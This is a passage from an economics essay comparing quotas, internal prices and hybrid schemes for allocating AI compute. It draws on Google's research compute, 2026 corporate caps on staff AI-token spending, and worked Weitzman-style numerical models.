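Luan's explanation is plausible, but he had led engineering at OpenAI and was explaining why OpenAI won. Dean, speaking from inside Google, said only that he would "somewhat agree" with it. He had written a one-page memo in which he called it stupid to fragment the company's resources. Brain and the rest of Google Research had separate projects on language models and on models that also handle images, and DeepMind had its own projects of both kinds. Dean proposed a single effort to build one model, which became Gemini. His complaint was about people as well as chips. It also covered DeepMind, which was run from the top down, and abolishing Brain's credits would not have merged the two labs' projects.

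### Allocation by priority

Since the merger, Google has kept a pool of compute for individual researchers, but Dai says that it shrinks whenever the company trains a large model, leaving researchers to compete for less. In 2024, according to Dai, one large training run led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and some people abandoned their work as a result.

Dai also says the new system affects which questions people study. Researchers who want more compute often choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini, since leaders find those easier to support. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, says some researchers at top labs work on language models although their interests lie elsewhere. They want compute and promotion, and they know they may get no chips otherwise.

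If Dai is right, Google's researchers change the work they do, rather than overstating its value as units expecting a quota do in the earlier model. An organisation should want this if its leaders know better than its researchers which questions matter, but it loses out if only the person who proposes a project can see its value. Dai's own project may be an example of such a loss. He had photographed a board game and asked Gemini who was winning, and neither Gemini nor its rivals could answer. He wanted to work on this kind of visual reasoning, decided that he would never get enough compute for it at Google, and left to found a company called Elorian.

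Google describes its process as "rigorous" and "ongoing", and says it gives compute to the most important priorities while balancing customers' current needs against long-term research. It doesn't address the 2024 pause in its statement in the Los Angeles Times. Dai is the main source for the claims about the shrinking pool, the pause and the effect on research questions.

The process may also be less orderly than Google suggests. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report, cites unnamed people who say that Google co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal process and moves compute to projects he considers important. The report also describes Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind until August 2026, as frustrated at how little compute went to long-term research. Brin may well know things that the formal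 process misses. But if a founder can take chips away at any time, researchers can't plan around the chips they were promised, and they have a reason to use them quickly on something that will show results.

### Did people leave because of compute?

Several well-known researchers have left Google and complained about compute, but their stories differ.

Ioannis Antonoglou had plenty of compute at DeepMind while he worked on AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players. He later worked on Gemini and felt that Google gave too little compute to post-training, the stage that refines a model after its main training. He and a colleague, Misha Laskin, left in 2024 to found ReflectionAI. How well he did under DeepMind's priorities depended on whether they matched his own.

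Goldie left even though Google offered her more compute to stay. Her start-up, Ricursive Intelligence, has obtained about as much as Google offered, so the amount can't have been the deciding factor. She says that she no longer has to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission". Dai also values knowing that a start-up will get the compute it has paid for. Both would probably have complained less about a smaller quota that nobody could revoke.

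Luan would have given half of Google's chips to Shazeer, whom Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back from his own company. Less than two years later, Shazeer told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and he soon left for OpenAI. The order of events in the Journal's report suggests a motive for his departure but doesn't establish one.

Dai, Goldie and Antonoglou all run companies that compete for investors and staff, and they benefit if people believe that researchers with good ideas can't get chips at Google. Researchers whose projects Google favoured have less reason to talk to a reporter. These accounts are good evidence of how the system felt to people who lost out, but they can't show whether Google chose the wrong projects.

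In August 2026, *gemini is cooked but gcp is cooking*, by the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, declared that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab and blamed departures and "poor compute allocation". By October Google had released Gemini 4 Argon, which Alex Kantrowitz's interview *Sundar Pichai* (2026) describes as ahead of the latest public models from OpenAI and Anthropic on several kinds of benchmark. The release weakens the firm's case, though one strong model doesn't prove that Google allocated compute well, especially for research unrelated to Gemini.

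### What a large training run changes

When Brain's researchers mostly ran small experiments, an extra chip for one researcher displaced another's small experiment. Former employees told the Los Angeles Times that meaningful projects needed little compute then because models were small. With many small projects that have largely unrelated needs, b is likely to exceed k, and a price works well.

A very large training run raises k if researchers can draw chips away from it. The run spreads one job over thousands of chips that have to work in sync, so losing a small part of them can hold up the rest, much like Weitzman's missing ball bearings. Each additional block researchers take therefore costs the company more than the last. For the usual ten units with independent needs, raising k from 0.5 to 4 lowers the price advantage from 67.5 to −90. The researchers' total use still swings by 9.5 blocks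 in a typical week, but the swings now disrupt the company's most expensive project. The price advantage falls further if researchers' needs also rise together.

This is a strong reason for Google to fix how many chips go to the run and how many go to the researchers' pool. Google can still let researchers trade within the pool, because trades don't change its size. If the run takes 20 of the 100 blocks, ten researchers whose bids reflect only need still gain 81 by trading the remaining 80.

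So Google could have kept Brain's credits for small projects and had managers reserve a block of chips for Gemini. The case for ending the credits altogether needs another reason, perhaps that budgets distort bids too much when the pool is small, as in Weitzman's paper, or that managers know enough about the projects to choose between them.

Pausing whole projects to free chips loses more work than trimming every project, at least when each project can run on less. Suppose a training run needs 30 blocks from ten projects that have ten each. Cutting every project by three blocks loses work worth 690. Stopping three projects loses 900, and more if some never restart, as Dai says happened. Stopping some projects can still be better if experiments don't work on seven blocks, or if the managers can tell which three projects are worth least.

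### Chips that Google could sell

Google also rents its chips to customers, so every chip that DeepMind uses has a price outside the company. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, says that "every TPU has three suitors" at Google, and that a speculative project has a hard time competing with a paying customer.

Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, told Kantrowitz in October 2026 that the cloud business is always giving up some short-term revenue to leave compute for frontier AI. He said DeepMind's needs take precedence over the long-term plans that Google's other businesses make from their forecasts and contracts, according to Mint's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says company is giving up short-term cloud revenue* (2026). Pichai also said that finding capacity for a new customer in 2027 would be "incredibly difficult" and that Google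 had leased some short-term capacity elsewhere to serve its existing customers.

Outlook India's *Google Cloud Is "Forgoing" Revenue For AI Research, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) reports that Google Cloud took in $24.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 82 percent more than a year earlier, and had contracts for about $513.9 billion of future work. Pichai did not say how much revenue Google was giving up for AI research.

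If Google can rent out any spare chip at the market rate, DeepMind's compute has a flat supply cost, which would favour a price if that rate were stable. But the Hindustan Times cites an estimate that the cost of renting one common type of Nvidia chip on a yearly contract rose by 60 percent in a year. The AI advances that make DeepMind want more chips also make customers pay more for them, and this kind of correlation favours a quota over a price fixed in advance. Google has also promised much of its capacity to customers and can't quickly build more. Pichai says Google's compute today reflects decisions he made in 2024.

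An internal price that followed the market rate would deal with the correlation, but not with the problem of ability to pay. The cloud business earns money from a chip at once, while a research project may earn it years later, in Search or another part of the company. If both had to bid from their own revenue, Cloud would win chips that were worth more in DeepMind's hands. Google could correct this by giving DeepMind a large budget, but choosing the right budget would require much the same knowledge as choosing the right quota.

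A weakness of a reserved quota is that it doesn't show what the chips would earn elsewhere. But Google could still record what customers would have paid for the last thousand chips DeepMind receives, and ask whether the research done on them is worth at least that much.

In Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* (2026), Pichai says that limits on AI researchers' compute are "also good" because they encourage more efficient algorithms. Whether they do depends on who gets the chips a researcher saves. With credits or a fixed quota, a researcher who makes an experiment run on half the chips can run a second one. When managers allocate chips by priority, the saved chips may go to another team, so the researcher has less reason to look for savings.

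## Caps on staff spending on AI tools in 2026

Unlike Google, which divides chips it already owns, most companies buy AI by the token from outside suppliers. In 2026, several of them went from urging staff to use as much AI as possible to capping what each person could spend, which is a quota in dollars. These caps applied to people directing AI tools, who have careers and managers to think about, so AI agents under the same caps might behave differently. Uber, the ride-hailing company, keeps separate spending tiers for agents that run without an engineer, as its engineer Medisetty explains in *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (2026).

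### From leaderboards to caps

At first, many companies gave staff AI tools for free, and some praised the heaviest users. An employee at Meta built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's model Claude, which ranked the top 250 users among more than 85,000 staff. According to Clubic's *Chez Meta, les employés préféraient l'IA d'un concurrent*, which draws on reporting by The Information, Meta's staff used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user accounted for 281 billion, about 400 times the average. Some employees left agents running for hours without a task just to climb the ranking.

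Meta took the leaderboard down two days after the story appeared. People Matters' *Meta launches AI leaderboard to track employees, then shuts it down* quotes the closing message, in which the company gave the data leak as its reason and didn't mention waste. Estimates of the tokens' cost range from $221 million, in IBTimes UK's *Meta Employees Burned $221M in AI Tokens in One Month*, to about $900 million at Claude's public prices, in Clubic's article. The higher estimate, which works out at $15 per million tokens, is probably too high because suppliers charge only a tenth of the normal input price for stored text that an agent sends again. Meta's real price is not public.

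Mint, citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon closed its own leaderboard because some staff were doing tasks that solved no problem but raised their rank. People Matters' *AI enthusiasm meets budget reality as Walmart restricts internal tool usage* adds that workers had set up unnecessary bots to raise their rank. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, reportedly told them, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI."

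Uber also ranked its engineers by AI use and urged them to use Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, as much as possible, according to *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026). Uber then used up its AI budget for the year in the first quarter, according to *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026), or in the first four months, according to Mint's *Uber's AI bill got so high*. The firmest evidence comes from Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, who told The Information in April that the money was already gone.

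Uber then capped each employee's spending at $1,500 a month on each AI coding tool, as a spokesperson confirmed, according to Lung (2026) in *Uber caps staff use of AI coding tools after blowing its budget*. Spending on one tool didn't count towards the limit on another, so somebody who used both Claude Code and Cursor could spend $3,000 a month, although some later reports described the cap as simply $1,500 per employee. By late August, according to Medisetty, Uber had one shared spending tier for all of an engineer's interactive tools, but Medisetty doesn't give its size.

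Apple allowed its engineers far more. According to Gurman's *Apple lowers internal AI usage budgets in move to reduce spending*, it lowered the daily cap for some of them from $300 to $200 in October and was planning to go as low as $100 for some teams. Many groups outside engineering already had a $100 daily cap, which Apple considered cutting to $25 for some. Gurman's sources are unnamed, and Apple declined to comment.

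Tesla's limit of $200 a week took effect on July 6. Before then, its software engineers had regularly used thousands of dollars' worth of tokens a week, according to The Decoder's *Tesla caps employee AI spending at $200 per week*. Outlook Business' *Tesla to Impose $200 Weekly Limit on AI Usage, Exempts Beta Versions* reports that Tesla, too, had dashboards that ranked staff by token use, and that it has not commented publicly on the cap. Walmart had given staff unlimited use of Code Puppy, its in-house agent for jobs such as spreadsheets and presentations. Kang's *Walmart caps usage of an AI tool for employees after high demand* reports that each employee now gets a set number of tokens, but that staff still have access to Claude and ChatGPT.

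Reports conflict on whether Microsoft has capped staff use of AI tools. ITPro's *Microsoft has joined the growing list of companies cracking down on ‘tokenmaxxing’* describes limits on staff, while ITPro's *Apple set to cap employee AI use amid rising costs* describes new guidance with "no formal cap". The leaked guidance, quoted in The Indian Express' *Why Microsoft is cracking down on ‘tokenmaxxing’ despite strong earnings*, fits the second account better. It gives every division a token budget target but no figure. Microsoft also made an OpenAI model the default in place of more expensive Claude models.

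| Company | Limit | Roughly, per month | Basis of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, by June | $1,500 a month for each coding tool | $1,500 per tool | Company spokesperson |
| Apple, some engineers, from October | $200 a day | $4,200 | Unnamed sources |
| Tesla, from July | $200 a week | $870 | Leaked memo |
| Walmart, by June | A set number of tokens in one tool | Unknown | Unnamed sources |
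| Microsoft, in August | Budget targets for divisions | No figure per person | Leaked memo and guidance |

Caps at other companies vary just as widely. SemiAnalysis spoke to more than 50 corporate customers and found monthly caps of $250 or $500 per person at some and about $2,000 at others, according to IBTimes UK. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, sets weekly limits from $500 to $5,000 by role and seniority, according to IT之家's *员工每月烧掉数千美元 Token，Salesforce“吃不消了”拟设 AI 使用预算*, a Chinese summary of reporting by Business Insider. Setting caps by role uses what the company already knows about who needs more, so the caps match true needs more closely.

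### Why companies capped use instead of charging for it

On the simple formula, these companies should have charged for tokens, because they bought them at a fixed outside rate and k was close to zero. The rate changes over time. For example, Higgins reports in *Downward momentum on AI prices could be coming* that OpenAI undercut Anthropic when it released GPT-6.2 in November. But a company could pass on each new rate.

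Staff paid nothing for the AI tools they used. That was reasonable while suppliers charged a flat fee, because extra use cost the company nothing either. PYMNTS's *Walmart Curbs Employee AI Use as Demand Spikes* (2026) explains that annual licences had given finance departments a cost they could forecast, and that billing by the token made that cost unpredictable. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic moved from a flat fee to charging for use. After such a change, employers paid for every token, but staff still paid nothing.

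Where a leaderboard rewarded use, staff in effect faced a price below zero. The one-unit example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an employee's work with AI has a marginal value of 46 − 2x in half the weeks and 34 − 2x in the other half, where x is the number of blocks of compute used, and the company buys compute at a flat 20 per block.

| What the company does | Average blocks used | Expected gain |
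|---|---|---|
| Gives compute away | 20 | 9 |
| Gives it away and runs a leaderboard worth 5 per block to the employee | 22.5 | −47.25 |
| Caps use at 10 blocks | 10 | 100 |
| Charges 20, which the employee feels in full | 10 | 109 |

Charging for compute gains 100 more than giving it away, and a cap achieves 91 of that 100, so a company that had ruled out charging could still get most of the benefit. The cap also stops the leaderboard from raising total use, because an employee who wants to climb it can't use more than ten blocks.

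Charging for AI use was hard to arrange because few employees would accept paying for work tools out of their wages, and a charge to a team's budget has little effect on an engineer who doesn't care about that budget. Accenture has come closer to a price, with a small free allowance and a charge to projects for use above it. IT之家's *不能再随便用* cites Alex Sobol, who co-founded a network for executives and blames growing AI bills partly on staff having no reason to limit their use.

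A company's own budget may have been another reason for a cap. Anthropic would have sold Uber another million tokens in May at the usual rate. But once the year's AI budget was spent, managers had to take the money from something else they had planned, and each further million tokens would probably have displaced something more important. The supply cost may therefore have seemed to rise steeply inside the company even though the market price was flat, and a steeply rising supply cost favours a quota.

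### Caps that few people reach

Some Apple employees told Gurman that few workers had been using their full $300 a day. Anyone who spent less than $200 a day before the cut can carry on as before, and tokens are still free to them. Gurman reports that the savings so far are therefore unclear, and that further cuts would have more effect.

A cap can cut the bill without affecting most people if a few people spend most of the money. TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use after one worker spent $28,000* reports that some Microsoft workers used between $10,000 and $28,000 of tokens a month. The median was about $300, but that figure comes from a tiny share of the workforce. Accenture found that fewer than 10 percent of users and workflows accounted for most of the cost in nearly every deployment it examined, according to *Our AI agent experience*, an opinion piece by Cohen and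 Joe Mohen (2026).

Suppose 90 employees spend $300 a month each and ten spend $10,000 each, for a total of $127,000. A monthly cap of $1,500 per person would lower the total to $42,000 and affect only those ten. A cap of $12,000 would save nothing. Whether the company is better off without the $85,000 of use depends on what the ten employees were doing with it.

Even a cap that nobody normally reaches limits the cost of an accident. A daily cap does this better than a monthly one, since a runaway agent could use a month's allowance in one night. But a daily cap prevents useful bursts of work. An Apple engineer with $200 a day can spend $4,200 in a month of 21 working days, but not $500 in one day. Under Uber's monthly cap, an engineer could spend $500 in one day and less later in the month. Uneven spending costs a company nothing extra when the token price is constant, so a monthly cap is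 better unless runaway agents are the main worry.

When a cap covers only certain tools, people switch to others. Tesla's doesn't apply to test versions of products from xAI, another of Elon Musk's companies. Mint's *Tesla puts the brakes on AI costs, caps staff spending at ₹19,000* notes that this pushes heavy users towards xAI's Grok and Cursor's own model, although many of Tesla's engineers prefer Claude. SemiAnalysis found workers elsewhere who wrote early drafts in Microsoft 365 Copilot because it didn't count against their budgets, and saved Claude for harder tasks. Switching helps the company if the uncapped tool costs it little, but part of the saving disappears if that tool also bills by the token. Before Uber introduced the shared tier, its cap also encouraged switching, because an engineer who ran out in Claude Code could continue in Cursor with another $1,500, even if Cursor suited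 the job less well.

### Exemptions as a new round of requests

Most of these caps allow exceptions. At Apple, employees who need more can ask senior leaders for an exemption. At Tesla, they need a manager's approval, and at Uber, a manager approves moves to a higher tier. Some of Accenture's environments receive hundreds of requests a day to lift individual limits, according to a paper from the firm that Cohen cites.

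Granting an exemption requires someone to judge how much compute another person needs, which the cap was meant to avoid. In the example with a flat cost of 20, the ideal amount is 13 blocks in a high-need week and 7 in a low-need week. Users have a reason to ask for more than the cap of ten in either week, because the next block is worth 26 to their work in a high-need week and 14 in a low-need week, and they don't pay for it.

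Raising the limit to 13 gains 9 if need is high. If need is low, it loses 27, because it takes the user from three blocks over the ideal amount to six. Exemptions therefore help only if more than three quarters of them go to people with high needs. If the approver says yes to everybody, the expected gain falls from 100 to 91. An approver who never made a mistake would raise it to 104.5. This is still less than the 109 from a charge, because employees with low need don't ask for a lower cap.

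Asking for more than the cap allows takes time, which deters weak requests much as a charge would. But a charge only moves money between a company's accounts, while the time that the employee and the approver spend on a request is lost. Sending requests to senior leaders, as Apple does, probably deters more requests, including some good ones. Senior leaders also usually know less about the work than the employee's own manager. Employees may also hesitate for reasons that wouldn't affect an AI agent. Some Apple staff took the lower caps as a sign of wider cost cutting and possible layoffs, and an employee worried about their job may not want to draw attention to how much they spend on AI tools.

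Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping* describes two advertising agencies that give the approver more evidence. At Brainlabs, an employee who reaches the limit reviews the results with a department head and moves to the next tier if the work is good. PMG limits staff to $50 a day, and those who hit the limit more than once may get a larger budget or advice about using other models. A reviewer who can see finished work doesn't have to rely on a forecast, which is easier to exaggerate. The method suits steady users better than someone with an unusual new project, who has no finished work to show yet.

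### The case for caps and the case against

The main argument for caps is that free use is wasteful. Matt Kropp, a technology chief at Boston Consulting Group, told Bloomberg that few companies know how to budget for AI and that "there is definitely waste happening". Roast, another agency in Digiday's article, has capped its staff since March. Its head of AI, John Campbell, says the cap makes people think about what they use tokens for and has stopped some from using AI for repetitive tasks that ordinary software might do better. Dept, a third agency, caps teams instead of individuals, so a busy member can use what a colleague doesn't need, as with the pooled credits at Google Brain.

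Supporters of caps also argue that suppliers are selling tokens cheaply for now, so companies should learn thrift before prices rise. Opponents also expect prices to rise, but think companies should therefore use as many tokens as they can now. Recent prices don't support either argument very well. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the expense-management company Ramp, says in IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills* that competition is pushing down the prices of the best models.

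A better argument against early caps is that people need time to learn what the tools are good for. Kropp thinks that restricting use while employees are still learning "could be counterproductive". Cisco let its developers use unlimited tokens for months, which its product chief, Jeetu Patel, compared to learning to ride a bicycle. He now plans to give managers budgets. Waiting to set budgets makes sense because at the start neither the company nor its staff can say what another thousand dollars of tokens would be worth, and a cap would keep them from finding out.

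Cohen and Mohen oppose all caps. They think managers should compare what a finished piece of work costs with and without AI. At one company they are involved with, three people who had never built a website made one in three days for a few hundred dollars of tokens, after an agency had quoted $60,000. If the result was as good as they say, the first few hundred dollars can be extremely well spent, which is an argument against very low caps, such as $100 a month. But Uber's cap would have allowed this spending. A $1,500 cap restricts only spending above that amount, which may be worth much less.

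### What happened to spending and output

Uber has published the most detailed figures. The number of weekly users of its AI agents grew sevenfold from February to August and their weekly requests grew 9.4-fold, while total spending roughly levelled off after April. For one model that Uber tracked throughout, the cost per thousand requests fell by almost 34 percent from its peak. The cost per session fell by 52 percent from its June peak.

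Much of the saving Medisetty describes came from removing unintended waste. For example, a supplier can store a conversation so that the customer doesn't pay full price to process it again with each message. Storing it costs 1.25 times the normal input price for five minutes or twice the normal price for an hour, and each reuse costs a tenth of the normal price. Uber's engineers often paused for more than fiveminutes, so the stored copy expired and Uber paid to store the conversation again. If an engineer sends five messages ten minutes apart, and the conversation stays about the same length, the five-minute setting costs a total of 6.25 times the normal price, and the one-hour setting costs 2.4 times. Uber changed the setting for everyone. A cap or a charge might have led a few engineers to discover this, but most would have done less work instead.

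Naga says costs fell because Uber treated efficiency as an engineering problem, "not because we've restricted access." Uber introduced caps, spending alerts and cost displays in the same months, so its figures can't show how much each contributed. They also don't show the effect on useful output. Agents now account for more than 70 percent of the code changes engineers submit, but Andrew Macdonald, Uber's chief operating officer, said in May that he couldn't yet connect such numbers to more useful features for customers.

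Rippling, which makes software for managing staff, introduced monthly caps in August and began sending more tasks to cheaper models. It had expected tokens to cost as much as 40 percent of its budget for research and development staff, but now expects 10 to 15 percent. Token use stayed near its peak, so most of the expected saving must come from paying less per token.

The only claim about output under a cap comes from a leaked memo at Salesforce, a business software company. According to the memo, one team tried token budgets, and by the second month it was spending well below its budget with no effect on its output. The company then set monthly budgets of $500 or $1,000 for technical roles in several departments and $100 for other roles, although a spokesperson denies that it has uniform individual budgets across the company. The memo, as IT之家 relays it, doesn't explain how Salesforce measured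 output. If the team was spending well below its budget, the budget was no longer limiting its spending. Perhaps staff had become more careful once they knew their spending was being tracked.

Ramp's data show that business spending on AI has slowed while token use has kept growing, which Kharazian attributes mostly to lower prices. The slowdown therefore can't establish how caps affect work. To measure how much work a cap prevents, a company could raise it for a month for randomly chosen teams and compare their output with that of the other teams.

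## A free allowance with a charge above it

A company can also let staff exceed a spending limit if somebody pays for the excess. Since October 1, 2026, Accenture, a large consulting firm, has funded $29 of Claude use per employee each month from a central budget and charged anything above that to a project or team. Cox (2026) describes the internal announcement in *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude*, published by the news site 404 Media. TechRadar's *Accenture employees will only be able to spend $29 on Claude* (2026) calls the $29 a soft limit, which is more accurate than the cap implied by 404 Media's headline.

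Cox also saw three messages from employees. One, whose use costs more than $500 a month, worried about the effect on project costs and asked how to get a Premium account faster. Another, who spends $500 to $1,000 a month building and testing a tool for several clients, called the change "disappointing". A third had lost access to Claude altogether. Accenture's spokesperson told Cox that the firm makes AI available to all its people and aims to provide "the right tool for the right work".

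Three messages are too few to tell what most of the staff think, but they suggest that some employees care about a charge to their project. Their first response was to look for a way around it. A Premium plan includes $250 of tokens a week, about $1,080 a month, which would cover everything these two heavy users now spend. Their next token would then cost their projects nothing, so an upgrade works like an exemption from a cap.

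According to the announcement, Accenture also reviews licences periodically and may reassign them, partly based on "usage patterns". If staff can lose a licence through light use, they have a reason to run Claude when they don't need it.

A small allowance makes sense for a company that buys tokens at a fixed rate. In the earlier example with a flat cost of 20, the ideal amounts are 13 blocks in a high-need week and 7 in a low-need week. If the company charges 20 for each block above the allowance, an allowance of up to seven blocks doesn't change what the unit uses, because the unit would have bought those blocks anyway. With an allowance of ten, the unit uses three blocks too many in every low-need week, which loses an average of 4.5.

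A free allowance of $29 is too small to change the price of the last token for someone who spends $500 a month. If the allowance were as large as the caps that SemiAnalysis found elsewhere, which start at $250 a month, many employees would have no reason to economise. But Accenture's $29 still leaves small wasteful jobs free. In June, 404 Media reported on leaked audio about Accenture's efforts to stop non-technical workers from using tokens on trivial tasks such as turning PDFs into slides. Someone who does this a few times a month may never exceed the allowance.

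### Paying units for what they leave unused

The allowance matters more when the marginal supply cost rises with the amount supplied. In the original example, that cost is 10 + x and the unit's marginal value is 46 − 2x or 34 − 2x, so the ideal amounts are 12 and 8. Suppose the allocator grants ten free blocks and charges 22 for each one above that. In a high-need week the unit buys two more and reaches 12. In a low-need week the unit uses all ten, because the tenth block is worth 14 to it and is free. Using two blocks more than the ideal loses 6. The average loss over both kinds of week is therefore 3, compared with 6 for a plain quota and 1.5 for a posted price.

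Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, proposed a mixed scheme for pollution in which firms receive permits, pay a charge for pollution beyond them, and get a payment for permits they leave unused. Oxera's *Analysis of the Interactions and Combinations of Tax and Permit Trading Instruments* (2003) describes such a charge as a ceiling on the permit price and the payment as a floor under it. When firms can trade permits, none will pay more than the charge for a permit or sell one for less than the payment.

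The scheme also works for a single unit that has nobody to trade with. Let the quota be 10, the charge 22 and the refund 18 for each unused block. The allocator gets these numbers from the supply cost at the two ideal amounts, since 10 + 12 = 22 and 10 + 8 = 18. The unit then solves

high need: 46 − 2x = 22, which gives x = 12;
low need: 34 − 2x = 18, which gives x = 8.

The average loss is zero. The unit pays only 44 in a high-need week and receives 36 in a low-need week. Under the posted price it pays 260 or 140, which may be harder for a team with a fixed budget to accept.

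The refund leads the unit to give up its two unused blocks. With a refund below 14, the unit would keep all ten, because even the tenth is worth 14 to its work. At 16 it would give up one block, at 18 it gives up two, and at 20 it would give up three, which is too many. Raising the charge for blocks above the quota makes no difference in a low-need week, because the unit isn't buying any extra.

An allocator could avoid the refund in this example by cutting the free allowance to eight. The unit would use eight blocks in a low-need week and buy four more at 22 in a high-need week, so the loss would again be zero. But the allocator would have to know how low the unit's needs can fall. In a very quiet week with a marginal value of 28 − 2x, the ideal would be six blocks, but the unit would still use its eight free ones, at a loss of 6. With the refund of 18, it would use five, at a loss of 1.5.

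AI suppliers also sell contracts without refunds. According to IT Brief New Zealand, Anthropic asks business customers to commit to a monthly amount, based on its own estimate of their token use, and they owe that amount even if they use less. Tokens within the commitment therefore cost the customer nothing extra. If the customer charges its staff the full token rate all month, they may not use all the tokens it has already paid for. A company that expects to fall short of its commitment would do better to lower its internal charge until its use reaches the committed amount.

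A refund also makes every extra block of quota worth at least 18, even to a unit with no work, because the unit can return it for cash. If quotas depend on requests, even an idle unit will ask for as much as possible. The allocator should therefore base quotas on something units can't easily influence before it offers refunds.

### The objection from full price schedules

Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, argue that Weitzman's comparison unnecessarily limits the regulator to a single tax rate, although the harm from another ton of pollution may rise with the total. If the tax rate rises with the harm, the firm pays for all the harm it causes and chooses the right amount of pollution, whatever its clean-up costs turn out to be.

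For compute, the allocator would set the price schedule equal to the supply cost line, charging a unit that has used x blocks 10 + x for the next one. The eighth block then costs about 18 and the twelfth about 22. A high-need unit stops at 12 blocks, where 46 − 2x = 10 + x, and a low-need unit stops at 8.

Kaplow and Shavell point out that a price schedule takes less information than either simple rule, because the allocator needs to know only the supply cost. To post a price of 20 or grant a quota of 10, it also has to estimate the value of the unit's work. To choose the charge of 22 and the refund of 18, it has to know how far off that estimate could be as well. They don't think a schedule would be hard to follow, either, since taxpayers already look up their income tax in a table.

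Roberts and Spence also observed that a quota is itself a price schedule, with a price of zero up to the limit and an infinite price beyond it. The next table describes all five rules as price schedules. In the last column, the unit also has a hoarding motive, which the allocator misjudges by 3 in either direction. The allocator adds its estimate of this motive to every charge and refund, but the table omits that addition.

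| Rule | Price of a block below ten | Price of a block above ten | Average loss | Average loss with hoarding motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain quota | 0 | None for sale | 6 | 6 |
| Free allowance with a charge | 0 | 22 | 3 | 4.69 |
| Posted price | 20 | 20 | 1.5 | 4.875 |
| Quota with a charge and a refund | 18 | 22 | 0 | 3.375 |
| Full price schedule | Rises from 10 to 20 | Rises from 20 | 0 | 1.5 |

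With the refund, misjudging the unit's motive by 3 moves its use 1.5 blocks away from the ideal every week, for a loss of 3.375. Without the refund, the loss is the same in high-need weeks, but in low-need weeks the unit uses its ten free blocks whatever its motive, and the loss is 6. The free allowance now does slightly better than the posted price, because a stronger motive can't raise use in low-need weeks.

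An allowance of eight without a refund does even better, at 1.69, because the unit stays at exactly eight blocks in every low-need week. So if the allocator is confident about the unit's lowest needs, a small free allowance may discourage hoarding better than a refund.

The full schedule reduces the effect of hoarding because the price rises as the unit buys more. A high-need unit with a motive 3 stronger than expected stops where 49 − 2x = 10 + x, at 13 blocks, only one too many. But the supply cost is no longer the best schedule. To find a better one, let the price be p + sd when the unit has used d blocks more than the best quota q. At s = 0 this is a posted price, and as s grows it approaches a quota. The unit's departure from q is

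d = (θ + u)/(b + s),

and the organisation's average gain over a plain quota is

σ²/(b + s) − (b + k)(σ² + τ²)/(2(b + s)²).

This is largest when

**s = k + (b + k)τ²/σ².**

Without errors about hoarding, the price should rise at the same rate as the supply cost. With σ = 6 and τ = 3, it should rise by 1.75 per block instead of 1, which lowers the loss from 1.5 to 1.2. If the allocator misjudges the motive to hoard as much as it misjudges needs, the price should rise by 4 per block, and the loss is 3. So an allocator who can use schedules has to decide how steep the schedule should be, rather than choose between a price and a quota.

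Kaplow and Shavell concede that the schedule should change if supply costs and needs are correlated. They think correlation is usually unlikely for pollution, but it seems more likely for compute. Suppose supply costs 1.5 more than expected in high-need weeks and 1.5 less in low-need weeks, which was enough to cancel the posted price's advantage over the quota. Without a hoarding motive, the best schedule then rises by 2 per block and gains 3.375 over either the posted price or the quota.

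### Schedules for many units

A schedule is harder to use when many units share one supply, because the cost of a block depends on everyone's total. A unit that has used ten blocks can't tell from its own use whether the cluster is full. Weitzman's 1978 paper *Optimal Rewards for Economic Regulation* studies schedules in which each firm's payment depends only on its own actions. The compute example shows how well such schedules can work.

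Let each of n units face a price of p + sdᵢ, where dᵢ is its own departure from q. Without a hoarding motive, dᵢ = θᵢ/(b + s). Substituting this into the organisation's gain, with the extra supply cost of the swings in total use, gives a best slope of

s = k[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

and a gain over fixed quotas of nσ²/(2(b + s)). For the ten units with b = 2, σ = 6, k = 0.5 and independent needs, the slope is 0.5 and the gain is 72, between the posted price's 67.5 and the 81 from tradable quotas. When ρ is 0.5, the schedule still gains 37.9, although a posted price would do worse than fixed quotas. When needs are identical, the schedule gains 25.7, which is everything an allocator with full knowledge could gain.

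When needs differ, a schedule based on a unit's own use charges busy units more for their next block than it charges quiet ones, so busy units stop buying while that block is still worth more to them than it would be to a quiet unit. Kennedy, Laplante and Whittinton (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information*, describe the same trade-off for pollution, finding that the best schedule is steeper when the regulator is more uncertain about clean-up costs overall, and flatter when firms differ more in ways the regulator can observe.

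Kaplow and Shavell suggest several ways to make the price depend on the total instead. The regulator could announce the tax rate at the end of each week, once it knows how much everyone polluted. Firms would have to guess the rate in advance, much as they already predict next week's price of raw materials. The regulator could also post a rate at the start of each week and correct it afterwards. In both cases pollution would be at the wrong level in the early weeks, and a few large firms might change their behaviour to influence the next rate.

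Numbered tickets would avoid the guessing. The allocator issues more tickets than the units will ever use and charges a usage fee on each one equal to the cost of supplying that block. In the ten-unit example, the 100th ticket has a fee of 20, and the fee rises by 0.5 with each later ticket. In the week when eight units have high needs and two have low needs, the units use about 105 tickets if they can trade. The 105th ticket has a fee of about 22.5 and sells for nothing, while the 100th sells for about 2.5 because its fee is only 20. Every block therefore costs about 22.5 in total, the same as supplying one more. A fixed supply of 100 tickets would have prevented about five blocks of worthwhile use.

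### Weitzman's case for simple messages

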